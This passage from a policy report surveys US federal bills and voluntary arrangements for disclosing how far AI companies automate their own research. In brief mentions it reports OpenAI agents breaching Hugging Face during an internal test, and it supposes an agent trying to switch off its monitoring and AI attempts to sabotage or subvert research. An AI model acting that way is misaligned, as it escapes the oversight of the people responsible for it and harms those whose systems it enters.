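### The federal reporting rule that was never finished

The US government has tried mandatory, confidential reporting once. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand information. It set a temporary threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which California and New York later adopted. Companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected their models from theft, who held the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

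In January 2024, the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report information, especially safety test results. That September, Commerce proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter whether they had trained a covered model or acquired a large computing cluster, or planned to do so within six months. Commerce would then send questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer.

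The proposed topics did not include AI research automation, but the design had an advantage over SB 53 because it would have let the government ask follow-up questions, including about risks to national security. Under SB 53, California receives whatever the company chose to assess. The Commerce Department could arguably have asked a company how much automated AI research it was doing.

The Commerce Department took public comments until October 2024 and had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office. He revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it. The department then had no instruction to finish the rule and no political reason to. Critics had also argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies, not to regulate a civilian technology. No court ruled on that argument, and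 Congress did not repeal the power, so a later administration could try again. The episode suggests, however, that a reporting system based on an executive order may end when a new president takes office.

Federal policy currently relies on voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directs agencies to create a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed that September, also consists of voluntary commitments.

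### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It keeps California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but defines company size differently. A large frontier developer is one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. This definition would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which might fall below California's revenue threshold while doing a lot of automated research.

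Large developers would send a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement about one that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only officials with a specific need could read the reports, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. From 2028, Congress and the president would get a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. The penalty for a violation could reach $1 million, with each day counted separately.

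The FRONTIER Act defines incidents more broadly than California does. Loss of control of a frontier model would count even if nobody was hurt. Nobody was reported injured in the Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents, for example, so California's loss-of-control clause probably would not apply, while the FRONTIER Act's plausibly would. The bill also covers deception by models. A June draft did not, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted in a comparison with state laws.

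The July text could reveal the most about automation through outside inspection. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The verifier could examine unredacted records, systems and staff, and its work would explicitly cover internal use. It would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. If it thought automation mattered, it could ask for compute breakdowns or permission lists and describe them to the government, but the July text doesn't require it to.

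Trahan has since rewritten the bill. According to a Politico report summarized by Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the new version would expand incident reporting and make companies disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Politico uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI-assisted model building with little human involvement. The revision comes closer than any other current bill to requiring disclosure of AI research automation. However, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan released a section-by-section summary on November 19 but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It is therefore not yet clear which figures companies would report or who would receive them.

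The revision also changes what states could do. The July text would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. This could have left the country without any automation reporting, since the federal law would not have required it and a state that tried to might have been overruled. According to Trahan's summary, the revision would instead make federal law a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the remaining question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective." A state law requiring companies to report how much research AI does would provide more information, but a company could argue that it protects nobody directly.

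### Other bills in Congress

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency from frontier developers, and would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

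*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, compares the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. For AI research automation, the evaluators seem more useful than the approvals, because they could see changes in how a company does research as they happen, while an approval process may begin only when the resulting model is ready to sell.

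Several narrower bills have the same limitation as release reports. MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency access to models and information about their training before release. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Based on the details in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill might not apply to the incident that prompted it.

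A Senate bill, S. 2938, would require government officials to run a testing program for advanced AI and then write a plan for permanent oversight. According to the bill text on congress.wiki, the plan would have to analyze results on several capabilities, including "automated AI development capabilities." The tests would measure what models can do, not how companies use them.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require developers to publish safety plans and reports on new models, and to notify the Commerce Department of major incidents. Registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

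| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main reporting duty | Covers AI research automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In House committee | Quarterly summaries of internal-use risk; incidents within 72 hours | Only if an assessment or verifier raises it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary released, full text awaited | Adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement | Yes, in terms not yet public |
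| SAFE AI Act | Outline, not introduced | Safety frameworks and incidents | Possibly, through evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | Announced December 3 | Approval before release | Probably only at release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | Incidents within 15 days | No |
| American AI Security Act | In House committees | Model access and training information before release | No |
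| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Major incidents, plus outside reviews | Only if a reviewer raises it |

The federal proposals differ on whistleblowers. Anthropic's draft would protect them, but the July FRONTIER Act gives employees no protected way to report violations, a failing that ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes. The sponsors dropped the June draft's section on whistleblowers, but members of the public could still file incident reports, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, notes. That route helps an employee who knows about an incident and is willing to risk being identified, but it does little for one who knows only that people have stopped checking the AI's work.

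None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help the stricter versions. But with a Republican president, the scope and timing of any law remain uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

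### An invented case

Suppose a large frontier developer tracks the share of its research projects that AI leads, meaning that AI chooses the experiments and a person only approves the plan. In one quarter, the share rises from 10 to 50 percent. Nobody is hurt, nobody steals a model, monitoring detects no deception, and the company releases nothing new.

In California, neither the incident rules nor the duty to publish a report at release would apply. The company would still have to send the state its quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A careful company might say in the summary that AI now leads half its research and that it has changed its monitoring to match. Another company could conclude that catastrophic risk was still low and leave the figure out, which would probably be legal as long as the summary wasn't materially false or misleading. The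 public would not see the figure even if the company included it. New York's law would probably have the same result from January.

The EU code might require a company to update an existing model report if the change seriously undermined the company's earlier case that the risks were acceptable. The company would make that judgment first, and the duty might not apply if the model doing the research had never been placed on the European market.

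The July version of the FRONTIER Act would add a second summary, sent to the Commerce Department, with the same weakness as California's. If the company was large enough to need a licensed verifier, the verifier might discover the change within six months and report it. Under the SAFE AI Act, an evaluator working inside the company might notice sooner. Under the MONITOR Act, the change would probably go unreported until the company sought approval for its next model, and under the AI Kill Switch Act it would go unreported unless there was an incident. ARI's proposed report on material shifts in automation would cover such a change directly, but no bill in Congress has clearly adopted that proposal.

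The revised FRONTIER Act is the pending bill most likely to require the company to disclose its research automation. Whether it does will depend on how the final text defines recursive self-improvement. If the definition requires AI to build new models with little human involvement, a company whose staff still lead half the research and approve the rest could argue that it has nothing to disclose.

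## The case for voluntary disclosure

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the most developed case for voluntary disclosure in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress (IFP) in August. They think that companies should tell the public far more than they do now about how they automate research, but that Congress should not force them to. Others are wary of a legal duty to disclose because nobody yet knows which figures matter, or because they want less regulation of AI in general.

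### What IFP wants companies to publish

IFP sorts the information into five categories. It would leave the first three to the companies and use the law for the last two.

| Category | Examples | IFP's preferred route |
|---|---|---|
| General AI capabilities and the science of AI | Internal models' performance on long or messy tasks; how much capability improves with more compute | Voluntary publication |
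| Capabilities needed for AI research | Scores on coding, chip design, running experiments, choosing hypotheses and directing a team | Voluntary publication |
| A company's own automation | Research staffing and AI use; compute for AI-designed and human-designed experiments; how often people review AI's work | Voluntary publication |
| Risk management and incidents | Safety frameworks, the steps taken to carry them out, and incidents arising from automation | Legal duty, with frameworks made public and incidents reported to government |
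| Model behavior specifications | Documents setting out the values and norms a model should follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec | Legal duty to publish |

Forecasters need the first category, though its connection to automation may not be obvious. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math. IFP notes that outsiders understand little about how the amount and variety of this training affect what models can do. If the resulting skills don't carry over to work without a clear correct answer, such as deciding what to research, automation could stall.

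The third category has the most direct evidence. It includes many of the CSET workshop's indicators and a breakdown of what is driving each company's progress, such as better data, better algorithms or more training.

Companies used to publish much of the technical material. IFP points out that OpenAI described the design, training and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how compute, data and model design affect capability. IFP wants employees to press their leaders to resume publishing, and industry bodies to promote it as a norm. Employees may have some leverage, because many of them signed the July letter on pacing AI development.

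IFP considers the risks of publication manageable. Leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the general technical findings, so publishing them would change little. Figures on a single company's automation are more commercially sensitive, but IFP thinks the public interest in them outweighs that. It makes an exception for some details of new breakthroughs that foreign companies have not matched.

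### Where IFP draws the line

IFP wants Congress to require transparency about risk management, incidents and model behavior specifications, and to protect whistleblowers. It says it does not recommend legal mandates for the other information, but gives little explanation. Its general tests for near-term policy suggest two reasons. A measure should have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automation turns out not to be dangerous, and it should not create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

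Companies could choose whether to disclose some of the most useful evidence about oversight. A company would have to publish its plan for managing the risks of AI research, but not how often a person checks the AI's work. A government could read a sensible plan without learning that staff had stopped following it, unless an incident or a whistleblower revealed the problem.

IFP also thinks that one of the bills that would be effective is the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, which would require companies to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, the ability to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. This requirement concerns what a model can do and would not produce a regular account of how much research AI is doing. IFP therefore seems willing to make companies report a dangerous level of automation, while letting them decide whether to publish figures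 on automation below that level.

IFP also proposes a way for the government to learn more without a statutory list of indicators. It wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside frontier developers, where they could see major research projects and internal deployments. IFP had earlier proposed expanding CAISI to 184 people. Staff on site could notice changes that no standard form covers. But unless Congress also gave them a right of entry, they would see only what the company agreed to show them.

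### The argument from flexibility

The CSET workshop report, which shares an author (Saif Khan) with IFP's report, contains a fuller argument against strict requirements, although it does not take a side. The argument starts with how immature the indicators are. CSET describes its own list as incomplete and initial, and if Congress wrote such a list into law, companies might have to keep reporting figures that were no longer useful.

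A few years ago, the share of code written by AI might have seemed an obvious metric to require companies to disclose. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that several frontier developers now report that AI generates most of their new code. Once the share is that high, it cannot rise much further, and a better measure is how large a project AI can complete alone. A company publishing voluntarily could switch to that measure the next month.

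Congress could reduce this problem by letting an agency revise the list, so this is mainly an argument against writing specific indicators into a statute. But agencies can also be slow, as with the Commerce Department's unfinished reporting rule.

The other half of the argument is that informal channels already work. Some workshop participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally with agencies. A strict duty to disclose could give company lawyers more say over what companies share, and CSET suggests that governments use informal requests, invited testimony and partnerships where they can. The participants' accounts are useful, but only some of them gave this view, and the group as a whole disagreed about how much disclosure should be mandatory. The accounts also support private briefings better than they support IFP's plan, because informal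 sharing may keep officials well informed without telling the public anything.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar argument about safety information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum accepts that governments may require reports of serious incidents, but wants precise definitions and would leave near-misses to voluntary channels. For example, a company might readily warn its competitors that an AI agent had tried and failed to switch off its monitoring, but hesitate if the warning could trigger a formal report and an investigation. The Forum's members have an interest in this conclusion because a reporting duty would bind them. Whether legal duties make companies less candid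 is an empirical question.

### Opposition to any reporting duty

Some people would object even to a flexible duty to disclose. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, wrote in 2026 that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America," as CGTN (2026) reported. He has also dismissed outside assessments of AI models as "pseudoscience," according to Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Neither remark was about research automation, but his general view that regulation slows American companies in a race they need to win would apply to a requirement to report on it.

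The best argument for waiting combines this concern about burden with doubt about acceleration. A reporting duty would certainly require staff time, legal review and a government office to read the reports. Its main benefit depends on automation making AI progress much faster, which may not happen. Even IFP, which takes the risk seriously, accepts that full automation might only keep progress going at its current rate. In August it found only limited evidence that automation was already speeding up progress. Sarma and colleagues wrote in October that the size of any acceleration was unclear, and that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda. On this view, Congress should wait until researchers know which figures would give warning of a real acceleration.

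This argument has more force against a long list of compulsory metrics than a short one, because companies' accounts already include some of the figures, such as spending on research compute and staff. The doubt about acceleration also comes partly from missing data. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, or how far AI's own ideas improve new models. If companies don't supply that information voluntarily, waiting for better evidence could mean waiting until the acceleration is obvious. The field also changes within months, so last summer's doubts are a poor guide to what Congress will face next year.

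### The voluntary arrangements so far

Voluntary commitments on AI safety have a mixed record. In July 2023, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic promised the Biden White House that they would test their models and work toward sharing information. A review a year later found that they had made progress on security and testing but had more to do to report publicly what their systems could do, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said yes.

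Companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) described these commitments as a response to fears of unchecked AI development. Both Chinese and American companies signed. This reach is an advantage of pledges, since a US reporting law would have little power over a developer that operates only in China.

The Frontier Model Forum now runs the main channel for sharing information between companies. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern." The last category includes models' ability to act autonomously, so it might cover a model that could do research unaided, but it probably would not cover figures on compute, staffing or human review. As of its May 2026 brief,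 the Forum had piloted the sharing only among its members and was still exploring how to include governments. IFP hopes the Forum will promote disclosure, but the Forum's *Publications* listed no title on AI research automation as of September.

CAISI has agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* describes the newer three. The agreements give the government a working relationship with the right companies, but their stated subjects are research and security testing of models, not how much of its own research a company delegates to its models.

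The terms of a voluntary arrangement can be secret. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, the White House met leading AI companies in August 2026 and settled on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, but did not publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to release it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework covers research automation.

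In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, OpenAI called for common measurements and incident reporting protocols across countries. The standards could cover progress toward recursive self-improvement and human oversight of automated research, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. They would not automatically lead to licensing or compulsory reviews before release. Shared definitions would make voluntarily disclosed figures much easier to compare, but they would not commit anyone to publishing those figures.

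### The White House Accord

The most prominent voluntary arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but it has no legal weight, as Eastland reported.

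The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent unintended hacking
- have an internal team check that these controls work and fix any problems
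- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports

None of these commitments mentions AI research automation or any indicator of it. They also do not include reports to the government or the public, since the auditors' findings go to the company's own board. An auditor might look at automation indirectly, for example by checking whether a company's monitoring covers the AI agents that run its experiments. The public would learn the result only if the company chose to release it.

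Companies and officials met on December 3 to set deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. None of the deadlines requires a company to publish a figure on automation.

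The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on common automation indicators. However, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such cooperation may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to pace AI development. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its commitments into law over time, but doing so would not add reporting on automation unless the commitments were first expanded to include it.

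### What the voluntary view has to show

IFP's plan depends on companies publishing unflattering figures as well as flattering ones. A company has much more reason to announce that AI has doubled its researchers' output than to announce that people now review half as much of the AI's work, or that its monitoring missed most staged attempts at sabotage. It could also quietly stop publishing a figure that no longer looked good.

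Competition makes candor harder because a company that reports subversion incidents may look more dangerous than rivals that report nothing. That would conflict with IFP's own rule that policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. An industry norm could solve the problem if every major developer followed it, but the developers with the worst figures would have the strongest reason not to.

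The case for voluntary disclosure would have good evidence behind it if several competing companies committed to publishing the same indicators, including some on human oversight, before they knew the results. They would also have to publish on schedule and keep doing so after a quarter with bad results.

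## The case for mandatory confidential reporting to government

If the developers with the worst figures have the most reason to stay silent, a law could require every developer to report the same figures. It could keep most of them confidential so that the requirement is easier to accept. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published the most detailed plan of this kind in August 2026. Rocco, in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, linked its release to recent AI cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

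Proposals for AI developers to report to government predate proposals for them to report on research automation. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. The Commerce Department proposed its unfinished reporting rule later that year. As late as May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) suggested that the White House use the Defense Production Act to require reports on only cybersecurity and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. The August blueprint added reports on how companies do AI research.

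### What companies would file

A company would have to report if it had trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and had spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. There is no revenue test. ARI expects the rule to cover only a handful of companies. Because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, the regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on what models can do. Until then, a company could run heavily automated research on someone else's model without having to report.

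The quarterly reports would be modeled on those of listed companies, and developers would have four business days to disclose a material change between reports. The reports would cover research automation in four broad functional categories, which Congress would write into the statute so that they outlast changes in how companies build AI. ARI names only one, "safety, evaluation, and oversight," and leaves subcategories and measurement rules to the regulator. This partly addresses the concern that a statutory list of indicators would soon be out of date, but it also gives an agency the hardest decisions.

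The main figure in each category would be the share of compute that goes to autonomous work, which an examiner can check against a company's usage logs. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours a human researcher would have needed for the same work, but only as a supplement. The compute figure could also separate experiments launched by AI agents from those launched by people, which the broader compute breakdowns count the same way.

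Each filing would also describe human review. The company would report what share of the AI's autonomous output a person examined, and compare its practices with a fixed test of meaningful oversight. The test asks whether:

- people can step in, and do, before the AI's work enters the wider research process
- the AI's output is small and slow enough for a supervisor to properly assess each separate action
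- the supervisor has enough information and resources to check that the system is safe
- the review rules keep people in real control of decisions the AI makes on its own

The second condition is very demanding. In September, Anthropic said that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering inside the company at any given time, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. If each agent finished one piece of work an hour and a person needed only a minute to assess it, Anthropic would need 500 people reviewing around the clock. The largest developers would probably fail this condition in their first filing. The blueprint requires companies to report their status but doesn't say that failing would be a violation. The government would learn little from a "no" every quarter, so the review rates would probably be more useful than the pass-or-fail result.

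### An invented filing

Suppose a developer files the figures below after an ordinary quarter. The first three categories are guesses, since the blueprint doesn't name them.

| Category (invented figures) | Compute going to autonomous work, previous quarter | Compute going to autonomous work, this quarter | Autonomous output that a person examined, this quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 40% | 42% | 30% |
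| Running experiments | 25% | 27% | 20% |
| Choosing research directions | 2% | 3% | 100% |
| Safety, evaluation and oversight | 20% | 21% | 50% |

For comparison, Scripps News reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26 percent of the company's research and development in September, though that is a share of the work, not the compute. The hypothetical company would attach its answers to the oversight test and might add an estimate that its agents did the work of 3,000 researchers. Because its automation has risen gradually in every category, the quarterly report is enough.

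Halfway through the next quarter, on a Monday, the company lets its agents launch follow-up experiments without asking anyone. Until then, the agents produced 10,000 results a week, and staff examined 2,000 of them, or 20 percent. Within two weeks the agents are producing 40,000 a week, and staff still examine 2,000, now 5 percent. The share of experiment compute going to autonomous work has risen from 27 to 60 percent. A manager notices the change on the Wednesday of the third week.

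The company would then have until the following Tuesday to tell the government the new compute share and any response the change had triggered under the company's own safety framework. For example, agents might lose permission to launch experiments when human review falls below 10 percent. Without the four-day rule, the government would not learn of the change until after the quarter ended.

The blueprint is inconsistent about when the filing period starts. Its main text gives a company four business days from discovering the change, but its summary table counts from the change itself. Under the table's version, the filing in this example was due on the first Friday, before the manager had noticed the change.

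More seriously, the blueprint never defines "material." Under securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Listed companies already apply this definition to cyberattacks and must disclose an attack within four business days if they judge it material, as CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains. Even so, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for guidance on what counts as material when companies disclose AI risks. Automation filings would need more guidance than that, because their readers would be officials, not investors, and nobody has said what a reasonable official would consider important.

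The jump from 27 to 60 percent would presumably qualify, but other cases are less clear. If the company laid off half its reviewers, human review would fall by half with no increase in automation. The company could argue that it had no gain to report, since the blueprint's table calls for measures of "material R&D automation gains." Or it might let AI choose research directions, which takes little compute but gives AI a lot of influence. The table's third row would show this only if the regulator made direction-setting a separate category.

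The regulator could set a numerical trigger, such as a rise of ten percentage points. That is easy to apply, but a company could avoid it by going up nine points at a time. A general standard would cover more cases, but the company's lawyers would be the first to decide whether it applied.

### Who would see the filings

Confidentiality makes it possible to require figures that companies guard closely. The regulator would have to secure the filings according to their sensitivity, and trade secrets would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. The public would get an annual report combining the companies' data, plus summaries of the information in the safety, evaluation and oversight category. ARI chose that category because it considers the information more useful to the public and less commercially sensitive than the rest. The claim about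 commercial sensitivity is debatable, because the category would presumably include defect rates and attempts by AI to subvert research, and companies have strong reasons to keep both quiet.

The government could check the filings. Developers would keep internal records, and if the regulator had questions about a filing, it could examine the company or send in an accredited private auditor. But the blueprint doesn't specify penalty amounts or what happens to a company that files late or not at all.

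ARI's protection for truthful disclosures covers only the act of reporting. If a company reports that its automation has passed a threshold in its safety framework, and the regulator finds that it never applied the safeguard it had promised for that point, the company could still be punished for the missing safeguard. What the regulator learns from a filing could also lead to heavier reporting duties and stricter standards in the next cycle.

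Companies might reasonably worry about who in government reads their reports. The blueprint says the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases on criteria it has not specified. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except one it favors.

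ARI's answer is to put limits in the statute. For instance, an emergency order to halt a company's work would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. These limits would constrain formal orders but do less to stop an official from using a confidential filing to pressure a company privately, which would be hard for outsiders to notice.

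The blueprint also leaves open which agency would receive the filings, though it gives the Commerce Department as an example. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described ARI's disclosure framework in October, while a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he would be familiar with the model for these filings.

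### Why automation would get its own reports

The blueprint would require every developer's safety framework to cover five areas of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Only automated AI research would have its own program of regular filings, and ARI gives three reasons for treating it separately.

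Automation could speed up progress in the other four areas. The regulator would update its safety standards on a fixed cycle, which works only if AI doesn't advance too far between updates. Officials who saw a jump in automation in a company's filing would know that the current standards might soon be obsolete. This reason for reporting is convincing as part of the full blueprint, but it would be weaker for a law that required reports without setting any standards.

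ARI also argues that human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so the government should set up reporting while people still follow the work. Oversight might not shrink, because AI can help with review too. But there is good reason to start early even if ARI is wrong about this, because officials would need a record from before automation grew to tell whether oversight had weakened.

The last reason is that the filings would provide evidence on whether automation leads to runaway acceleration or to a stall. The filings ARI describes would show how much work AI does and how much of it people check, but not how fast AI is improving. If autonomous work rose from 27 to 60 percent of experiment compute, an official still would not know whether progress had sped up. The regulator would have to add a measure of pace, such as compute efficiency.

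Sarma and colleagues, in their October paper for RAND, describe another danger that would justify reporting to the government. AI systems that do research have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so someone who secretly took control of one could influence the AI systems it helps build. Government security agencies could help more if they knew which companies gave AI the most access. The filings would be valuable to spies, since they would show where to attack.

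The RAND paper looks for policies that perform well whether AI progress is fast or slow. Confidential reporting does fairly well by that standard. If automation stalls, the companies and the government will have wasted some staff time, but the filings will help show that it stalled.

### Support from researchers and developers

The September paper by Chan and colleagues takes a position close to ARI's. It is hard to dismiss as the view of people hostile to the industry, because its authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as well as the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their participation doesn't commit the companies to anything, and the paper recommends only that policymakers "consider" requiring standardized reports to governments and third-party auditors. It groups the information to be reported by what a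 government would want to find out.

| Question | Information that Chan and colleagues suggest | Place in ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Could automation set off an intelligence explosion? | How far compute, data, slow processes and hard-to-automate tasks hold back progress; how R&D spending divides among people, experiments and running AI researchers | Compute for autonomous work, but no spending on people |
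| Has one begun? | Share of research contributions produced by AI; pace of AI progress | Compute for autonomous work, but no measure of pace |
| Are people still in control? | How a company decides to widen internal use of AI; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; how people oversee it; internal incidents | Human review in the filings; incidents under a separate duty |

The first two rows include much of what ARI's filings lack, but they would be harder to standardize. Compute can be counted, but identifying what is holding back a company's progress takes judgment, and two honest companies could give opposite answers. A law might sensibly require the countable items and ask for a written explanation of the rest.

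The two plans also differ on who should report. Chan and colleagues think stronger duties are most justified for companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability or has passed some meaningful level of it. Research ability is a better criterion here than training compute, because a model trained with modest compute could be an excellent researcher. A rule for the frontier would always apply to the leaders, while a fixed level would cover more companies as others caught up. Either would require a trusted test of research ability, whereas ARI's thresholds need only records of compute and spending. Chan and colleagues also propose that governments pay for independent measurement, and suggest that governments consider going beyond reporting, for example by placing auditors inside companies.

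The developers' own proposals are weaker on this point. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. In 2025, Anthropic proposed that companies publish a safety framework, keep copies of it for five years and issue a report with each new model. Its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. The draft bill based on it would let companies pay their outside evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, CNA reports. An evaluator might notice heavy automation of AI research, but the duties Anthropic has described do not include reporting regular figures on it.

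According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI released its blueprint in June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's later call for common standards does cover automated research, but would let companies keep their figures private.

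Advocacy groups agree more on binding rules in general than on these filings. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad group of organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without enforceable federal standards. They asked for mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards. The measures they called the minimum did not include quarterly reports on research automation.

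## The case for mandatory public disclosure

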